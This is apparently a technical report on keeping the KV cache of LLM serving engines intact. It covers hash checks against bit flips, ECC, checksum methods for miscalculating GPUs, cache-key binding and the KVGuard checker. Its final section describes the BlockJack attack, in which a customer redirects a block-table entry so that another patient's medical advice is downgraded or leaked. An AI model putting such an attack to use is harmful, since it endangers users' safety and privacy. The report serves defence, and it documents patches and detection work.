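Yamamoto and Matsuura added a check to vLLM that hashes each full block and rehashes it at every cache hit to compare the two hashes. The engine lists a block as cached as soon as it is full, but the GPU may still be writing the block's keys and values. The engine therefore waits for the model's current pass to finish, then copies the keys and values for all layers to the CPU and hashes them there. Each later hit requires another copy and hash before the request may use the block. If the hashes differ, the engine evicts the block and recomputes it from the prompt and the model's weights.

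The check took about 100 lines of new code. SHA-256 is stronger than the task requires, because it is designed to resist attackers who search for two inputs with the same hash, and random faults involve no attacker. A single parity bit, which records whether the number of ones is odd or even, would catch every single-bit flip. A fast non-cryptographic hash would also catch nearly all random changes to several bits. The patch was motivated by the threat of deliberate flips, and the vLLM maintainers declined it because they considered that threat implausible in current deployments.

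The check caught all 120 bit flips in a test covering four bit positions and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without faults. At 95% confidence, these counts alone rule out only a miss rate above about 2.5% and a false-alarm rate above 0.1%. The better reason to trust the check is that it compares bytes for exact equality. The tests mainly show that the code hashes the right bytes at the right time.

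A flip could also damage the stored hash instead of the block. The check would then fail and the engine would recompute an undamaged block, which takes a little time but does no other harm. This should be very rare, since a block in Qwen3-8B is about 74,000 times larger than its hash.

A block recomputed after an eviction may differ from the original in its last digits because of rounding, as with any other GPU result. The researchers saw such differences in 210 control runs without a fault, so a changed answer after a repair is not evidence that the repair failed.

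### Between the check and the use

If a block contains a single flipped bit when a scheduling cycle begins, the engine is guaranteed to detect it and discard the block before serving it in that cycle. One flip can therefore affect at most one batch of requests, however long the block would have stayed in the cache.

A bit flip can still affect one batch, because the GPU reads the block after the CPU has checked it and the bit can flip in between. A request also looks up its prefix only when it starts, but it reads the shared blocks again for every token it generates. If a bit flips halfway through an answer, the remaining tokens will use the damaged block, because no new cache hit triggers a check. vLLM adds and removes requests continuously, so "one batch" is best understood as all the requests using the block when the bit flips, and longer answers increase that number.

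Another gap exists when a block is new, because the engine lists the block before computing its hash. During that short interval, another request can match the block without any check. If a bit flips in the interval, the engine will hash the damaged bytes and every later comparison will pass. Values that were wrong when first stored will also pass. Yamamoto and Matsuura suggest computing the hash on the GPU, which would shorten both intervals but not eliminate them.

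The slowdown from the check under a realistic load is unknown. The researchers measured 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it. The check can't have made the engine faster, so the difference is noise. But they sent one request at a time on a workstation whose CPU and GPU share the same memory. At that speed a 128-token answer takes about nine seconds, so the time spent hashing 13.5 MiB would be barely noticeable.

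Most servers have separate GPU memory, so the engine would have to copy each block to the CPU over a slower connection. For the shop's six shared blocks, 100 requests per second would require copying and hashing about 1.3 GiB every second. A shared prompt of 10,000 tokens has 625 blocks, or about 1.4 GiB per request, so checking each block on every hit could become a bottleneck. An operator could check only some of the hits, but a corrupted block might then serve several batches before the engine detected the damage.

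### Error-correcting memory, recomputation and monitoring

Many GPUs already protect their memory with an error-correcting code (ECC). The hardware stores a few extra bits with each small piece of data and checks them against the data on every read. The usual type of code corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Cerberus*). Server memory commonly has eight extra bits for every 64 bits of data. GPU memory typically has half as much ECC data in proportion, with two extra bytes for every 32 bytes.

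Because ECC works on every read, it covers the time between the hash check and the use of the block. It also protects the model's weights. Working ECC would have corrected every flip in the experiments above before the model used the value, so the measured damage applies only to GPUs without active ECC or to the rare errors that get past it. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that GPUs with GDDR memory, the type used in graphics cards and workstations, commonly have ECC off by default.

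ECC guarantees nothing for three or more flipped bits. Such an error can look like a single flip elsewhere, so the hardware "corrects" a healthy bit and reports success. Using several layers of ECC can make this worse. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis in which a simple code inside the memory chip turned about 45% of double-bit errors into triple-bit errors, and the outer code then miscorrected about 55% of those as single flips. Together, these would turn roughly a quarter of double-bit errors into silent data corruption, which is wrong data that the hardware reports as normal. DDR5 memory has a design rule to prevent this interference between layers.

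One faulty component in a memory chip can corrupt several bits at once, because it may serve many neighbouring cells. NVIDIA's *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* tested GPU memory in a neutron beam and used the resulting error patterns to design better codes. Some of them reduced the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with the usual code, without using more check bits.

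Operators' logs mostly record detected errors, so they can't show how often silent errors occur. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run by Meta on 16,384 GPUs, in which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times, or once every 18 hours. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of records from a system with 1,168 GPUs. Double-bit errors were rare, and memory went over 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. In one case, though, the GPU failed to contain a memory error, which persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it.

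ECC and the hash check also differ in what happens after they detect an error. When NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs detect an error they can't correct, the driver terminates the affected application (NVIDIA, 2023). For an LLM server, that could mean losing every request in progress. A failed hash check requires discarding only one block, because the engine can rebuild it from the prompt. The two methods work well together because ECC repairs most flips, and the hash can catch errors that ECC has missed or miscorrected in a stored block. Neither fully protects against deliberate flips, and OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, repeats NVIDIA's advice not to rely on ECC alone against them.

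A simpler option is to recompute each shared block after a fixed number of requests. If the engine does this every 1,000 requests, a flip can affect at most about 1,000 requests, and about 500 on average if it occurs at a random time. This adds little computation for a popular prompt, since 999 of every 1,000 requests still use the cache. Recomputing would also replace a block that was damaged before its hash was computed. However, the operator never learns that a fault occurred, so a failing GPU could stay in service.

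Monitoring the answers is a much weaker check. A filter for repetitive or improbable text would catch most collapses, but these made up only 176 of the 2,075 trials in which a flip changed anything, or about one in 12. The harmed answers in the November study mostly looked like the model's ordinary mistakes. Monitoring may still be worthwhile for other reasons, but it is unlikely to find a flipped mantissa bit.

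### Expected damage from one flip

Suppose a flip hits the highest mantissa bit of a stored value, and 10,000 requests that the model would otherwise answer correctly then read the block. If h is the fraction of correct answers that become wrong, Yamamoto and Matsuura put the expected damage at h × 10,000 without a check and h times the batch size with one. For batches of 32, the expected number of wrong answers is:

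| Traffic resembles | No check | Recomputed every 1,000 requests (worst timing) | Hash check (full batch affected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 380 | 38 | 1.2 |
| MBPP+ | 29 | 2.9 | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 31 | 3.1 | 0.10 |

The hash check reduces the damage by a factor of about 300 in each row (10,000 requests divided by 32). With 100 requests, the factor would be about three.

These numbers go well beyond what the experiments tested. The persistence test stopped at 100 requests and counted changed answers rather than wrong ones. The harm rates come from one model, one system prompt and 30 locations, and the most damaging single flip harmed up to 5.8% of the answers. The detection test used batches of two. The numbers also apply only if a block stays in the cache long enough to serve 10,000 requests. This seems plausible for a popular system prompt, because the November study cites records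 from one large provider in which such blocks remained in use for up to 20 hours. At that lifetime, about eight requests per minute would be enough.

The table's figures also apply only when the flip hits a shared block. The shop's six blocks take up about 1/6,000 of the memory on an 80 GiB GPU, so a flip at a random location would rarely land there. Dividing the 380 wrong answers by 6,000 gives an expected 0.06 wrong answers per random flip, before any protection from ECC. The KV blocks of a short system prompt are therefore a small part of the problem of random faults.

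A random bit flip is much more likely to hit the model's weights than the six blocks, since Qwen3-8B's weights take up about 16 GB, more than 1,000 times as much memory. Huang and colleagues also found that models generally tolerated faults in the KV cache better than faults in the weights. The hash check wouldn't detect a damaged weight, because blocks computed with it would still match their own hashes.

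## Errors made during the calculation

A hash check can't detect an error made before the engine hashed the block. If the GPU computes 0.75 instead of 0.5 while processing the shop's system prompt, every customer who shares the prompt gets an answer based on the wrong number. Error-correcting memory doesn't help, because the error happened before the number reached memory. Catching this mistake requires a check on the calculation itself.

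### Processors that miscalculate

In 2021, Google and Meta reported that some processors in their data centres returned wrong results without warning. Khosla recounts that Google traced its errors to manufacturing defects in CPU cores, and that both companies saw more such errors than software engineers would expect.

Training large models has since exposed the same problem in GPUs and other AI chips. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six unexpected interruptions of its 54-day training run to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's six were only 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions (*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026), but that figure includes only the corruption that somebody noticed.

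*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed records from ByteDance, where a detection system called AEGIS found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. At the same rate, a server with eight GPUs would average one incident every 28 years. This average is misleading for a single server because all the faults were permanent defects that recurred on the same GPU, so a server with a defective GPU could have many incidents while most servers would never have one.

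Such GPUs are hard to find. In *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another ByteDance team examined 23 of them and found that standard stress tests missed more than 60%. Only a quarter of the cases were found before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked normal. When the researchers repeated the calculations that had gone wrong, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Some failed only for inputs in a certain range.

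The errors also varied greatly in size. On one of Lei and colleagues' GPUs, a multiplication that should have given −8.58 × 10²⁰ occasionally gave almost zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. On one of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs, the errors never exceeded about 0.001.

### A checksum carried through the multiplication

The usual check for these errors is algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Huang and Abraham introduced in 1984. It applies the row and column sums from the small matrix example to multiplication. To compute C = AB, the program adds a row to A containing A's column sums and a column to B containing B's row sums. The product then has an extra row and an extra column, which should equal C's column sums and row sums. If a single entry of C is wrong, one row sum and one column sum won't match. Together they locate the entry, and the size of the mismatch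 shows how to correct it. Many systems use only one set of sums, which is enough to detect a single error but not to locate it.

In an LLM, B is usually a fixed matrix of weights, so the engine can compute its row sums once and keep them. For example, multiplying the 120 tokens of customer A's input by a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns takes about 503 million multiplications, and the check adds about half a million, or 0.1%. If a bit in the weights flips after the row sums are stored, the product changes but the expected sums don't, so the check can also catch this error if the change is large enough.

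The actual slowdown is larger than expected from the arithmetic, because the GPU also has to read and add up the results. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) built the check into the GPU's multiplication programs and measured a slowdown of roughly 6–13% for three Qwen models. That figure doesn't include the overhead of choosing a tolerance.

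### Why the classical tolerance fails

The classical tolerance for rounding multiplies K, the number of products that the GPU adds to get one entry, by the unit roundoff u, which measures how coarsely a number format rounds. The program then scales K × u by the size of the matrices. The theorem behind this formula requires K × u to be at most 0.01. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, worked out the figures for K = 4,096:

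| Format | u | K × u |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.00000012 | 0.0005 |
| float16 | 0.00098 | 4 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0078 | 32 |

The condition matters because rounding errors can compound. In the worst case, each of the K steps multiplies the running total by 1 + u, for an overall factor of (1 + u)ᴷ. When K × u is tiny, this factor is almost exactly 1 + K × u, or 1.0005 for float32. For bfloat16, that approximation gives 33, but the true worst case is about 7 × 10¹³, so the theorem provides no usable limit. When Ma and colleagues ran the check in bfloat16 anyway, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

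Real rounding errors are far smaller than the worst case because they go in both directions and partly cancel, and because GPUs add up bfloat16 products in a wider format before rounding the total. Khosla therefore measured them by running 20,000 multiplications of random 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on one Tesla T4 GPU, with no injected faults. For each row, Khosla recorded the difference between the two sides as a fraction of the sum of the absolute values of the row's products.

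The aim was at most one false alarm per million multiplications. Each multiplication involves 4,096 row comparisons, so only about one row in four billion may exceed the tolerance. Khosla had only 80 million rows, and so fitted a standard extreme-value distribution to the largest 1% of the differences and extrapolated. This gave a tolerance of 3.14 × 10⁻⁶. A second fit, to the largest 0.1%, gave a value 6% higher.

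The false-alarm rate may be higher than one in a million. In a pilot run of 2,000 healthy multiplications, the largest difference was 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, which would have set off an alarm. At a rate of one in a million, the chance of a false alarm in 2,000 multiplications would be only 0.2%. The tolerance also applies to only one GPU model and one set of software, and Khosla warns against using it elsewhere.

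This tolerance produced the detection rates given earlier. The check detected 76% of single flips in exponent bits (304 of 400), below the 90% pass mark Khosla had set before collecting any data. It detected none of the flips in the lowest three mantissa bits over 600 samples, even though a third of the samples had two flips and another third had four.

The size of the numbers explains both results. Khosla's matrices contained random numbers between −1 and 1, so a typical entry of the product has a magnitude of about 21, while the tolerance for a row is about 13. Flipping an entry's sign changes it by twice its magnitude, so the check should miss the flip when the magnitude is below about 6.6. Roughly a quarter of the entries are that small, and the check missed 22% of sign flips. Flipping one of the lowest three mantissa bits changes an entry by at most about 3%, so the check would detect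 the flip only if the entry's magnitude exceeded 400, which practically never happens.

Detection of sign flips stayed between 73% and 81% as the length of the sums, K, rose from 512 to 8,192, because the rounding noise and the size of the entries grow at the same rate. Khosla had predicted that longer sums would make errors harder to find. The way the program adds up the results affected detection much more than K did. An earlier version that combined all the rows into a single total missed every sign and mantissa flip in 1,800 samples.

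### The same check on faulty machines

Khosla injected artificial faults, whereas Ma and colleagues tested defective machines. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent data corruption. They paired each one with a healthy machine and made the calculations fully repeatable, so any difference between the two had to come from the defect. They then trained a model in float32, where the classical tolerance is valid, applying the check to every linear layer. The check raised frequent alarms on one machine and few or none on the other 14.

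Nobody knows how many errors occurred while the check was running, so this doesn't mean that it misses 14 out of 15 errors. In a separate bfloat16 test without the check, three of the 15 machines made no errors in the parts of the model that the researchers compared. On the others, the share of wrong numbers in the attention layers' forward results ranged from zero to 2.9%. The researchers offer three possible explanations for the missing alarms, and later work by Zheng and colleagues provides some support for each.

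The errors may have been too small to exceed the tolerance. On one machine, about 0.5% of the attention outputs were wrong, by a factor of up to 1,120. Ma and colleagues estimated that even if all of these errors were in one row, its sum would change only about fivefold, which the tolerance would probably allow. Errors on the GPU that was never off by more than about 0.001 would be even harder to detect.

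The check may also have prevented some errors, because adding it kept the processors less busy and defective chips tend to fail under heavy load. Similarly, when Zheng and colleagues added detailed monitoring to two defective GPUs, their error rates fell. The random-fault model's assumption that faults don't depend on the check may therefore be wrong here.

The errors may also have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. Among Zheng and colleagues' 23 GPUs, the first detected error came from an ordinary matrix multiplication on only four. On the other 19, it came from operations such as attention, normalisation or moving data between parts of the model, although some of these also contain multiplications. In tests of different number formats, the four GPUs all multiplied correctly in bfloat16 and float16, the formats that LLMs mostly use, but failed in others, such as float32.

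AEGIS had better results in production by using checksums only to decide what to examine more closely. It uses the wider format in which GPUs add up products, so rounding hides fewer errors. When a checksum looks suspicious, the system saves a small part of the inputs and outputs, repeats the calculation when a GPU is idle, and compares the two results bit for bit. A false alarm therefore wastes only a little computation, and the tolerance can be tighter than if every alarm stopped the job. AEGIS also checks attention, and compares results that training already computes twice.

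Lei and colleagues report an overhead of 0.86% on jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. After they deployed AEGIS, other methods found only one further case, but those methods also miss defective GPUs, so the number of undetected errors is unknown. A serving engine could use the same two steps, though it would have fewer duplicate results to compare because it doesn't train the model. It would also have to repeat the calculation with the additions in the same order, because a different batch size could change that order and make a healthy GPU look faulty.

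### One check for the whole attention step

Ordinary ABFT covers one matrix multiplication at a time, but attention consists of two, with the exponential function and a division in between. Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, propose a single check for the entire step, called Flash-ABFT. The output of attention is a weighted average of the value vectors, so adding up the numbers in the output should give the same result as averaging the sums of the value vectors with the same weights:

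sum(oᵢ) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · sum(vⱼ)

Suppose there are two value vectors, (1, 2) and (3, 5), with weights 0.25 and 0.75. The output is (2.5, 4.25), whose entries add up to 6.75. The sums of the two vectors are 3 and 8, and their weighted average is also 6.75. The processor can append each vector's sum to the vector as an extra entry, so it computes the weighted average of the sums in the same pass as the output.

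The design is for a specialised chip, which the researchers simulated with bfloat16 arithmetic and double-precision checksums. The check added 4.55% to the chip's area and 1.53% to its power use on average. They flipped single bits at random in the chip's registers while it computed the first attention layer of four models. Depending on the model, the check detected 96.9–98.9% of the faults. Another 0.6–2.7% were false alarms, in which the flip hit the checker, and up to about 0.5% went undetected.

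These rates may not carry over to other layers, because the tolerance of 10⁻⁶ came from experiments on the tested layers with inputs of 256 tokens. The check should also miss a miscalculated weight aᵢⱼ, because the chip uses the same weights on both sides of the formula and both sums should change equally. Titopoulos and colleagues give one detection rate for all fault locations combined, so it is unclear how often this happened. They also assume that the keys and values arrive intact from memory. If a stored value is wrong, its sum will be wrong in the same way, so a serving system would still need the hash.

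### Cheaper checks

Altenbernd and colleagues tested a simpler method that only looks for results that are too large to be possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an entry of a product can't exceed the length of its row in A times the length of its column in B:

|Cᵢⱼ| ≤ ‖aᵢ‖ · ‖bⱼ‖

In the small matrix example, the first row of A is (1, 2) and the first column of B is (5, 7), so the limit is √5 × √74, or about 19.2. The correct entry is 19, so the check would catch a wrong result of 20 but miss 0 or −19. To save memory, the researchers use one limit for the whole matrix, the length of the longest row times the length of the longest column. Here that is 5 × 10 = 50, so 20 would pass. The limit is even looser for large matrices. With random vectors of 4,096 numbers, it is about 64 times the size of a typical entry in the product.

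Even so, in four ordinary LLMs, this test kept 99% of the detection capability of *V-ABFT*, a recent checksum method with an adaptive tolerance, and reduced the slowdown from checking by 87%. The 99% is relative to *V-ABFT*, not the share of all faults caught. Both methods mostly catch flips in exponent bits, which can make a number enormous, and miss many smaller errors. Neither raised a false alarm in the fault-free runs.

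The test did much worse on the router of a mixture-of-experts model, the small layer that decides which parts of the model process each token. It kept only 55% of the detection capability there, because a slight change in the router's output can send a token to the wrong part of the model. The researchers recommend checksums for this layer.

Another way to save time is to check only some layers. Huang and colleagues found that errors do more damage in layers whose output is shorter than their input, probably because the error becomes concentrated in fewer numbers. They therefore put checksums only on layers that shorten the data or keep it the same length. The checksums covered about 31% of the matrix arithmetic and prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults, depending on the model and task. They estimated the savings by counting operations rather than timing the computation.

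This selection leaves an important gap for the KV cache. In the Phi model, the reported share of arithmetic, 30.56%, exactly matches the combined share of the attention output layer and the last layer of the feed-forward block. The layer that computes queries, keys and values therefore has no check. Protecting the other two still helps, since their results feed into the keys and values of later layers. But if the GPU makes an error while computing the shop's keys or values, the wrong number goes straight into the cache.

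### Whether small errors matter

Every check described so far lets small errors through. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReaLM*, argue that this is often the right choice. They want to run chips at a lower voltage, which saves energy but causes frequent errors. Correcting every error would use up much of the energy saved. Their model multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products as 32-bit integers. These sums involve no rounding, so a checksum could detect any single error, however small. Their system tolerates errors only to avoid unnecessary corrections.

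One study flipped bits in the multiplication results and measured how much worse the models became. The calculations of queries, keys and values could withstand a few large errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones. Layers followed directly by normalisation were much more sensitive, because normalisation rescales all the numbers according to their average and spread, so one very large error distorts the rest.

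Xie and colleagues' circuit therefore repeats a multiplication only if it contains too many errors above a certain size. When they tested it on the key calculation of OPT-1.3B at reduced voltage, the increase in perplexity fell from 18.54 to 0.29. The circuit needed 1.42% more area and 1.79% more power. The remaining increase was largely deliberate, because they had set the thresholds to allow an increase of 0.3.

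In the experiments on stored blocks, however, even mantissa flips changed many answers and made some of them wrong. Khosla's check missed almost all mantissa flips.

Combining these results into one estimate of harm would be a mistake because the experiments differed. Khosla changed the products of random matrices and never ran a language model. Xie and colleagues changed matrix products inside a model and measured its average performance. Yamamoto and Matsuura changed numbers already in the cache, which many requests then read, and looked at individual answers. An error in a matrix product may disappear within a few layers or spread to every number the model computes afterwards.

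An experiment by Altenbernd and colleagues links the two kinds of study. They flipped bits in the results of linear layers, counting any change in the generated text, and found that most flips didn't change it. The share of undetected faults that changed the text fell when they turned off the KV cache, because the model then recomputed all keys and values at every step, so an error lasted for only one step instead of staying in the cache.

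If the GPU gets a value slightly wrong while processing the shop's system prompt, the error ends up in a shared block and has the same effect as a bit flipping there later. The checksum will probably miss the error, the hash will preserve it, and thousands of requests may read it. The same error while decoding customer A's answer can affect only that answer. The case for ignoring small errors is therefore reasonable for decoding but considerably weaker for shared prompts.

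A stricter check would also add the least computation per request on shared prompts. An engine could compute each shared block on two GPUs, using the same order of additions, and compare the results before other requests use the block. For a block that serves 10,000 requests, the extra computation per request would be negligible.

Repeating only the last step can miss faults that occurred earlier. Huang and colleagues tested a method that generates the first token of an answer twice from the same cache and starts again if the two tokens differ. The method caught 82% of the faults that lowered accuracy, and it delayed the first token by only 3.4%. Most of the faults it missed had already corrupted the cache during prefill, so both attempts used the same wrong numbers and could produce the same wrong token.

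## Intact data read by the wrong request

The hash check on stored blocks doesn't catch the error when customer B's row lists block 12 instead of block 3, because the engine compares block 12 with block 12's own hash and finds a match.

A commercial service had a failure of this kind in 2026. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes it to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that one group of GPUs handled prefill and sent the cache over a network to another group for decoding. The service accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the prefill GPUs could cache only 681,280. SGLang rejected prompts too long for that cache by replacing them with a one-token placeholder, but then let the requests continue. The prefill GPUs wrote one page of cache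 (SGLang's equivalent of a block), while the decoding GPUs read every page reserved for the request. The other pages still held data from earlier customers.

The problem affected 155 answers over two weeks. Customers received fluent text instead of an error message. Cloudflare's pre-launch tests had covered status codes and speed, but not the content of the answers.

The leftover pages were intact, so a hash stored with each page would have matched. A checksum can catch this failure only if its reference value is tied to the request. SGLang has a similar option, in which the decoding side verifies a checksum of the transferred cache. It is off by default because of its overhead, and it doesn't yet support every model design.

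### What a block has to be bound to

Binding means tying a block to the conditions under which a request may read it. There are six of these.

- **Tokens:** The block's own tokens and all the text before them must match.
- **Position:** Many models also encode a token's position in its key, so the same words further along in a prompt have different keys.
- **Model version:** Different weights produce different keys and values from the same tokens.
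- **Adapter:** An adapter changes the weights in use, so it has the same effect as a new version.
- **Numeric format:** The two bytes that represent 0.5 in bfloat16 represent 1.75 in float16.
- **Owner:** A request may lack permission to reuse a block even if every number in it is correct.

The lookup hash in vLLM binds a block to its tokens and position, and can also include an adapter's ID and a salt. It doesn't need to include the model version or numeric format as long as a single engine running one model keeps the cache in its own memory.

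An engine could bind each stored block to its text by computing the block's checksum over the lookup hash and the stored bytes together. On a later hit, it would recompute the checksum using the lookup hash that the new request expects. Block 12 would then fail the check for customer B, because its checksum includes the hash of a different text. This would catch a mismatch only at lookup. After that, the GPU follows the block table for every new token, and the entries in the table can be wrong too.

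### Fields missing from a shared cache's key

Large services often run many copies of an engine and let them share a store of cached blocks. The store looks up each block by its key, a short label computed from the request (unrelated to the keys in attention). Song and colleagues examined the code of three connectors that link vLLM to such stores. All three compute the key from the tokens and a few general facts, such as the model's name, but leave out the adapter, the weight version, the precision of the weights and the salt, although the engine has all of this information.

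Song and colleagues state what a correct label must do. Let x be the tokens and c the configuration, meaning all the settings under which an engine runs the request. KV(x, c) is the cached data and Key(x, c) is the label:

if KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂), then Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

if c₁ and c₂ may not share data, then Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

A tester can check the first rule by changing one setting while keeping the tokens and all other settings fixed. If the cached data changes but the label does not, the label omits that setting. To rule out rounding differences, the researchers ran a small model on a CPU, where repeated runs agreed bit for bit. The original label failed for all five settings they tried. Their improved label failed only for a constant in the position formula, which they had left out on purpose, and adding it fixed the problem.

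They also ran the test inside SGLang, with two workers (copies of the engine) writing the same documents to one store. When the label omitted the weight version, 42 of 45 pages had the same label but different bytes. The test covers only the settings that somebody thinks to list, so it can't show that a label is complete.

The improved label includes a hash of all the listed settings. Each setting needs a name that refers to the same thing on every machine and changes whenever the setting does. SGLang identifies an adapter by its name and file path. When the researchers replaced an adapter's weights without renaming the file, a new worker read the old adapter's data for the entire 5,376-token prefix. Their SGLang version therefore hashes the adapter's contents. Their vLLM version uses only the adapter's name, so it would probably still fail to detect a replacement under the same name.

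Omitting the weight version matters most during a rollout, when old and new versions of a model run side by side. In the tests, an old-version worker filled the store first:

| Situation | Accuracy with original label | Accuracy with improved label |
|---|---|---|
| New version handles a quarter of traffic | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| New version handles three quarters | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| New worker starts with an empty local cache | 0.73 | 0.92 |

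In the first case, the rate of stale reads was 0.24 with the original label. In the last case, all 100 requests read stale data. The improved label reduced stale reads to zero in every case.

Song and colleagues measured the effect of mixing versions mainly with pairs of models they had trained to label reviews in opposite ways, so most real updates would probably do less harm. The loss with these pairs fell from 14.3 percentage points for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 1.4 points, within the noise, for one with 32 billion. When an instruction-tuned model read data from the base model it was built on, its accuracy stayed at 0.94.

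Smaller model updates can still make a stale cache harmful. *CacheReforge* (2026) compared stale and fresh caches as an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B went through 32 updates. The updates raised the test score from 53.84% to 58.79% with a fresh cache, but only to 54.75% with the stale cache, so most of the improvement was lost. Some updates caused almost no error because they barely affected the cached data, so the number of versions between two caches is a poor measure of the harm.

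A small amount of wrong data can lower accuracy. When Song and colleagues replaced the cached data for only the first 33 tokens with data from the wrong adapter, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.76. Replacing more had little further effect.

The improved label caused no measurable delay, but it required more storage because the store could no longer merge incompatible copies. With four configurations, the same 12 prefixes took up 856 MB instead of 214 MB. When the store was too small for all the copies, throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second.

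### A shadow record for every block

A correct label ensures that the engine finds the right block at lookup. *KVGuard*, the checker that Cheong and colleagues built for vLLM and SGLang, covers what happens after lookup. For each block, it keeps a small shadow record of which requests may read or write the block and which token positions the engine has filled since last assigning it. In the shop example, block 3's record would list A and B as readers, while block 12's would list only the customer whose text the block holds.

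KVGuard uses these records in five checks:

| Check | When it runs | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engine assigns, shares or frees a block | A block is free before assignment, in use before sharing, and held by only one request before the engine frees it |
| 2 | The CPU has built the block table | The request has permission for every block in its row |
| 3 | The GPU has its copy of the table | The copy matches the CPU's table |
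| 4 | The GPU looks up an entry | The entry is in the request's own row and within its valid length |
| 5 | The GPU reads or writes a token's data | The request has permission, and any position it reads has been filled |

If the CPU puts 12 in B's row by mistake, the second check fails because B has no permission for block 12. If copying the table to the GPU introduces the error, the third check detects it.

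The fifth check would probably have caught the GLM-5.3 failure. When one machine sends cached data to another, KVGuard has the sender report how many positions it wrote, and the receiver marks only those as filled. The decoding machines would have raised an alarm when they reached the first page that the prefill machines had not written.

Cheong and colleagues reproduced the 29 past bugs they had collected and ran KVGuard on both the faulty and repaired versions of the software. KVGuard reported every bug and raised no alarms on the repaired versions. Some of these bugs guided its design, so this result shows that it covers the known types but doesn't measure how many unknown bugs it would find. KVGuard also found eight new violations, three in vLLM and five in SGLang, which are better evidence that it can find unknown bugs. In one, several answers generated in parallel for the same request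 shared a transfer channel, so their data ended up in one another's blocks.

Testing the answers would have missed many of these bugs. Most of the past bugs caused no visible change when the researchers reproduced them, although one made 276 accesses to another request's block in each run and changed 30 of 64 answers.

KVGuard increased the time per generated token with Qwen 2.5 14B by an average of 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. Generation with a one-billion-parameter model took about two to four times as long, because each step involves little other work. It took up to 11 times as long with long prompts. The shadow records needed at most 0.11% as much memory as the cache. Cheong and colleagues recommend KVGuard for testing during development or for a small sample of live traffic.

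KVGuard doesn't replace a complete label. If a shared store returns data from the wrong adapter, the engine will permit the request to read it, and all five checks should pass. Cheong and colleagues similarly exclude errors from colliding lookup hashes because these don't break any of the access rules.

### Redirecting a read on purpose

Wang and colleagues studied the same failure as an attack in *BlockJack*. The attacker is another customer of the service who can change one chosen entry in the block table but can't otherwise read or write the engine's memory. Changing an entry in the victim's row makes the victim's answer draw on the attacker's text. Changing one in the attacker's own row can make the attacker's answer reveal what the victim wrote, as it did for all seven models tested.

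The researchers measured the harm with 248 scenarios based on real patient messages. In one example, the victim reports crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats, while the attacker asks about mild chest pain that seems related to food and stress. The normal answer tells the victim to seek medical attention immediately and mentions a possible heart attack. After the change, the answer attributes the pain to food and stress and suggests a professional evaluation.

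Five other language models judged the answers. They looked for covert downgrades, in which the new answer recommended less urgent care than the original but still seemed to fit the victim's question. The rates were:

| Model giving the advice | Covert downgrades (lowest to highest judge) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 30.2–41.1% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 29.0–38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6–37.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.2–28.4% |
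| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1–26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1–19.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.2–31.9% |

The overall range of 5.2% to 41.1% partly reflects disagreement between the judges, especially about the smallest Llama model. The ranking is somewhat more reliable, since every judge placed both Gemma models among the three most affected. The researchers tested whether the judges could recognise an answer written for a different patient, but that test doesn't show that the judges rated urgency correctly. The rates also apply only after an attack has succeeded, because in these tests software changed the table entry directly.

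When the attacker asked about a different complaint, the share of downgrades hardly changed, but the share of answers that seemed to fit the victim's question fell by 11 to 19 percentage points. When the attacker described more serious symptoms, the share of downgrades fell by 8 to 13 points. Both results suggest that the model was basing its advice on the attacker's symptoms.

A random fault is very unlikely to cause this. In one of the researchers' setups, the block table took up 8 KiB, so a bit flip at a random place in 80 GiB of memory would have about a one in ten million chance of hitting it. Those odds don't apply to an attacker who can choose the location.

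### Comparing the table with an independent record

After Wang and colleagues reported the problem, the developers of vLLM and of Sonar, an engine based on vLLM, each wrote a patch that adds assignment validation. The engine keeps a separate record in host memory of the blocks its scheduler assigned to each request. Before using a table entry to read or write the cache, it compares the entry with this record. In the shop's case, the record lists 3 as B's third block, so the engine rejects an entry of 12.

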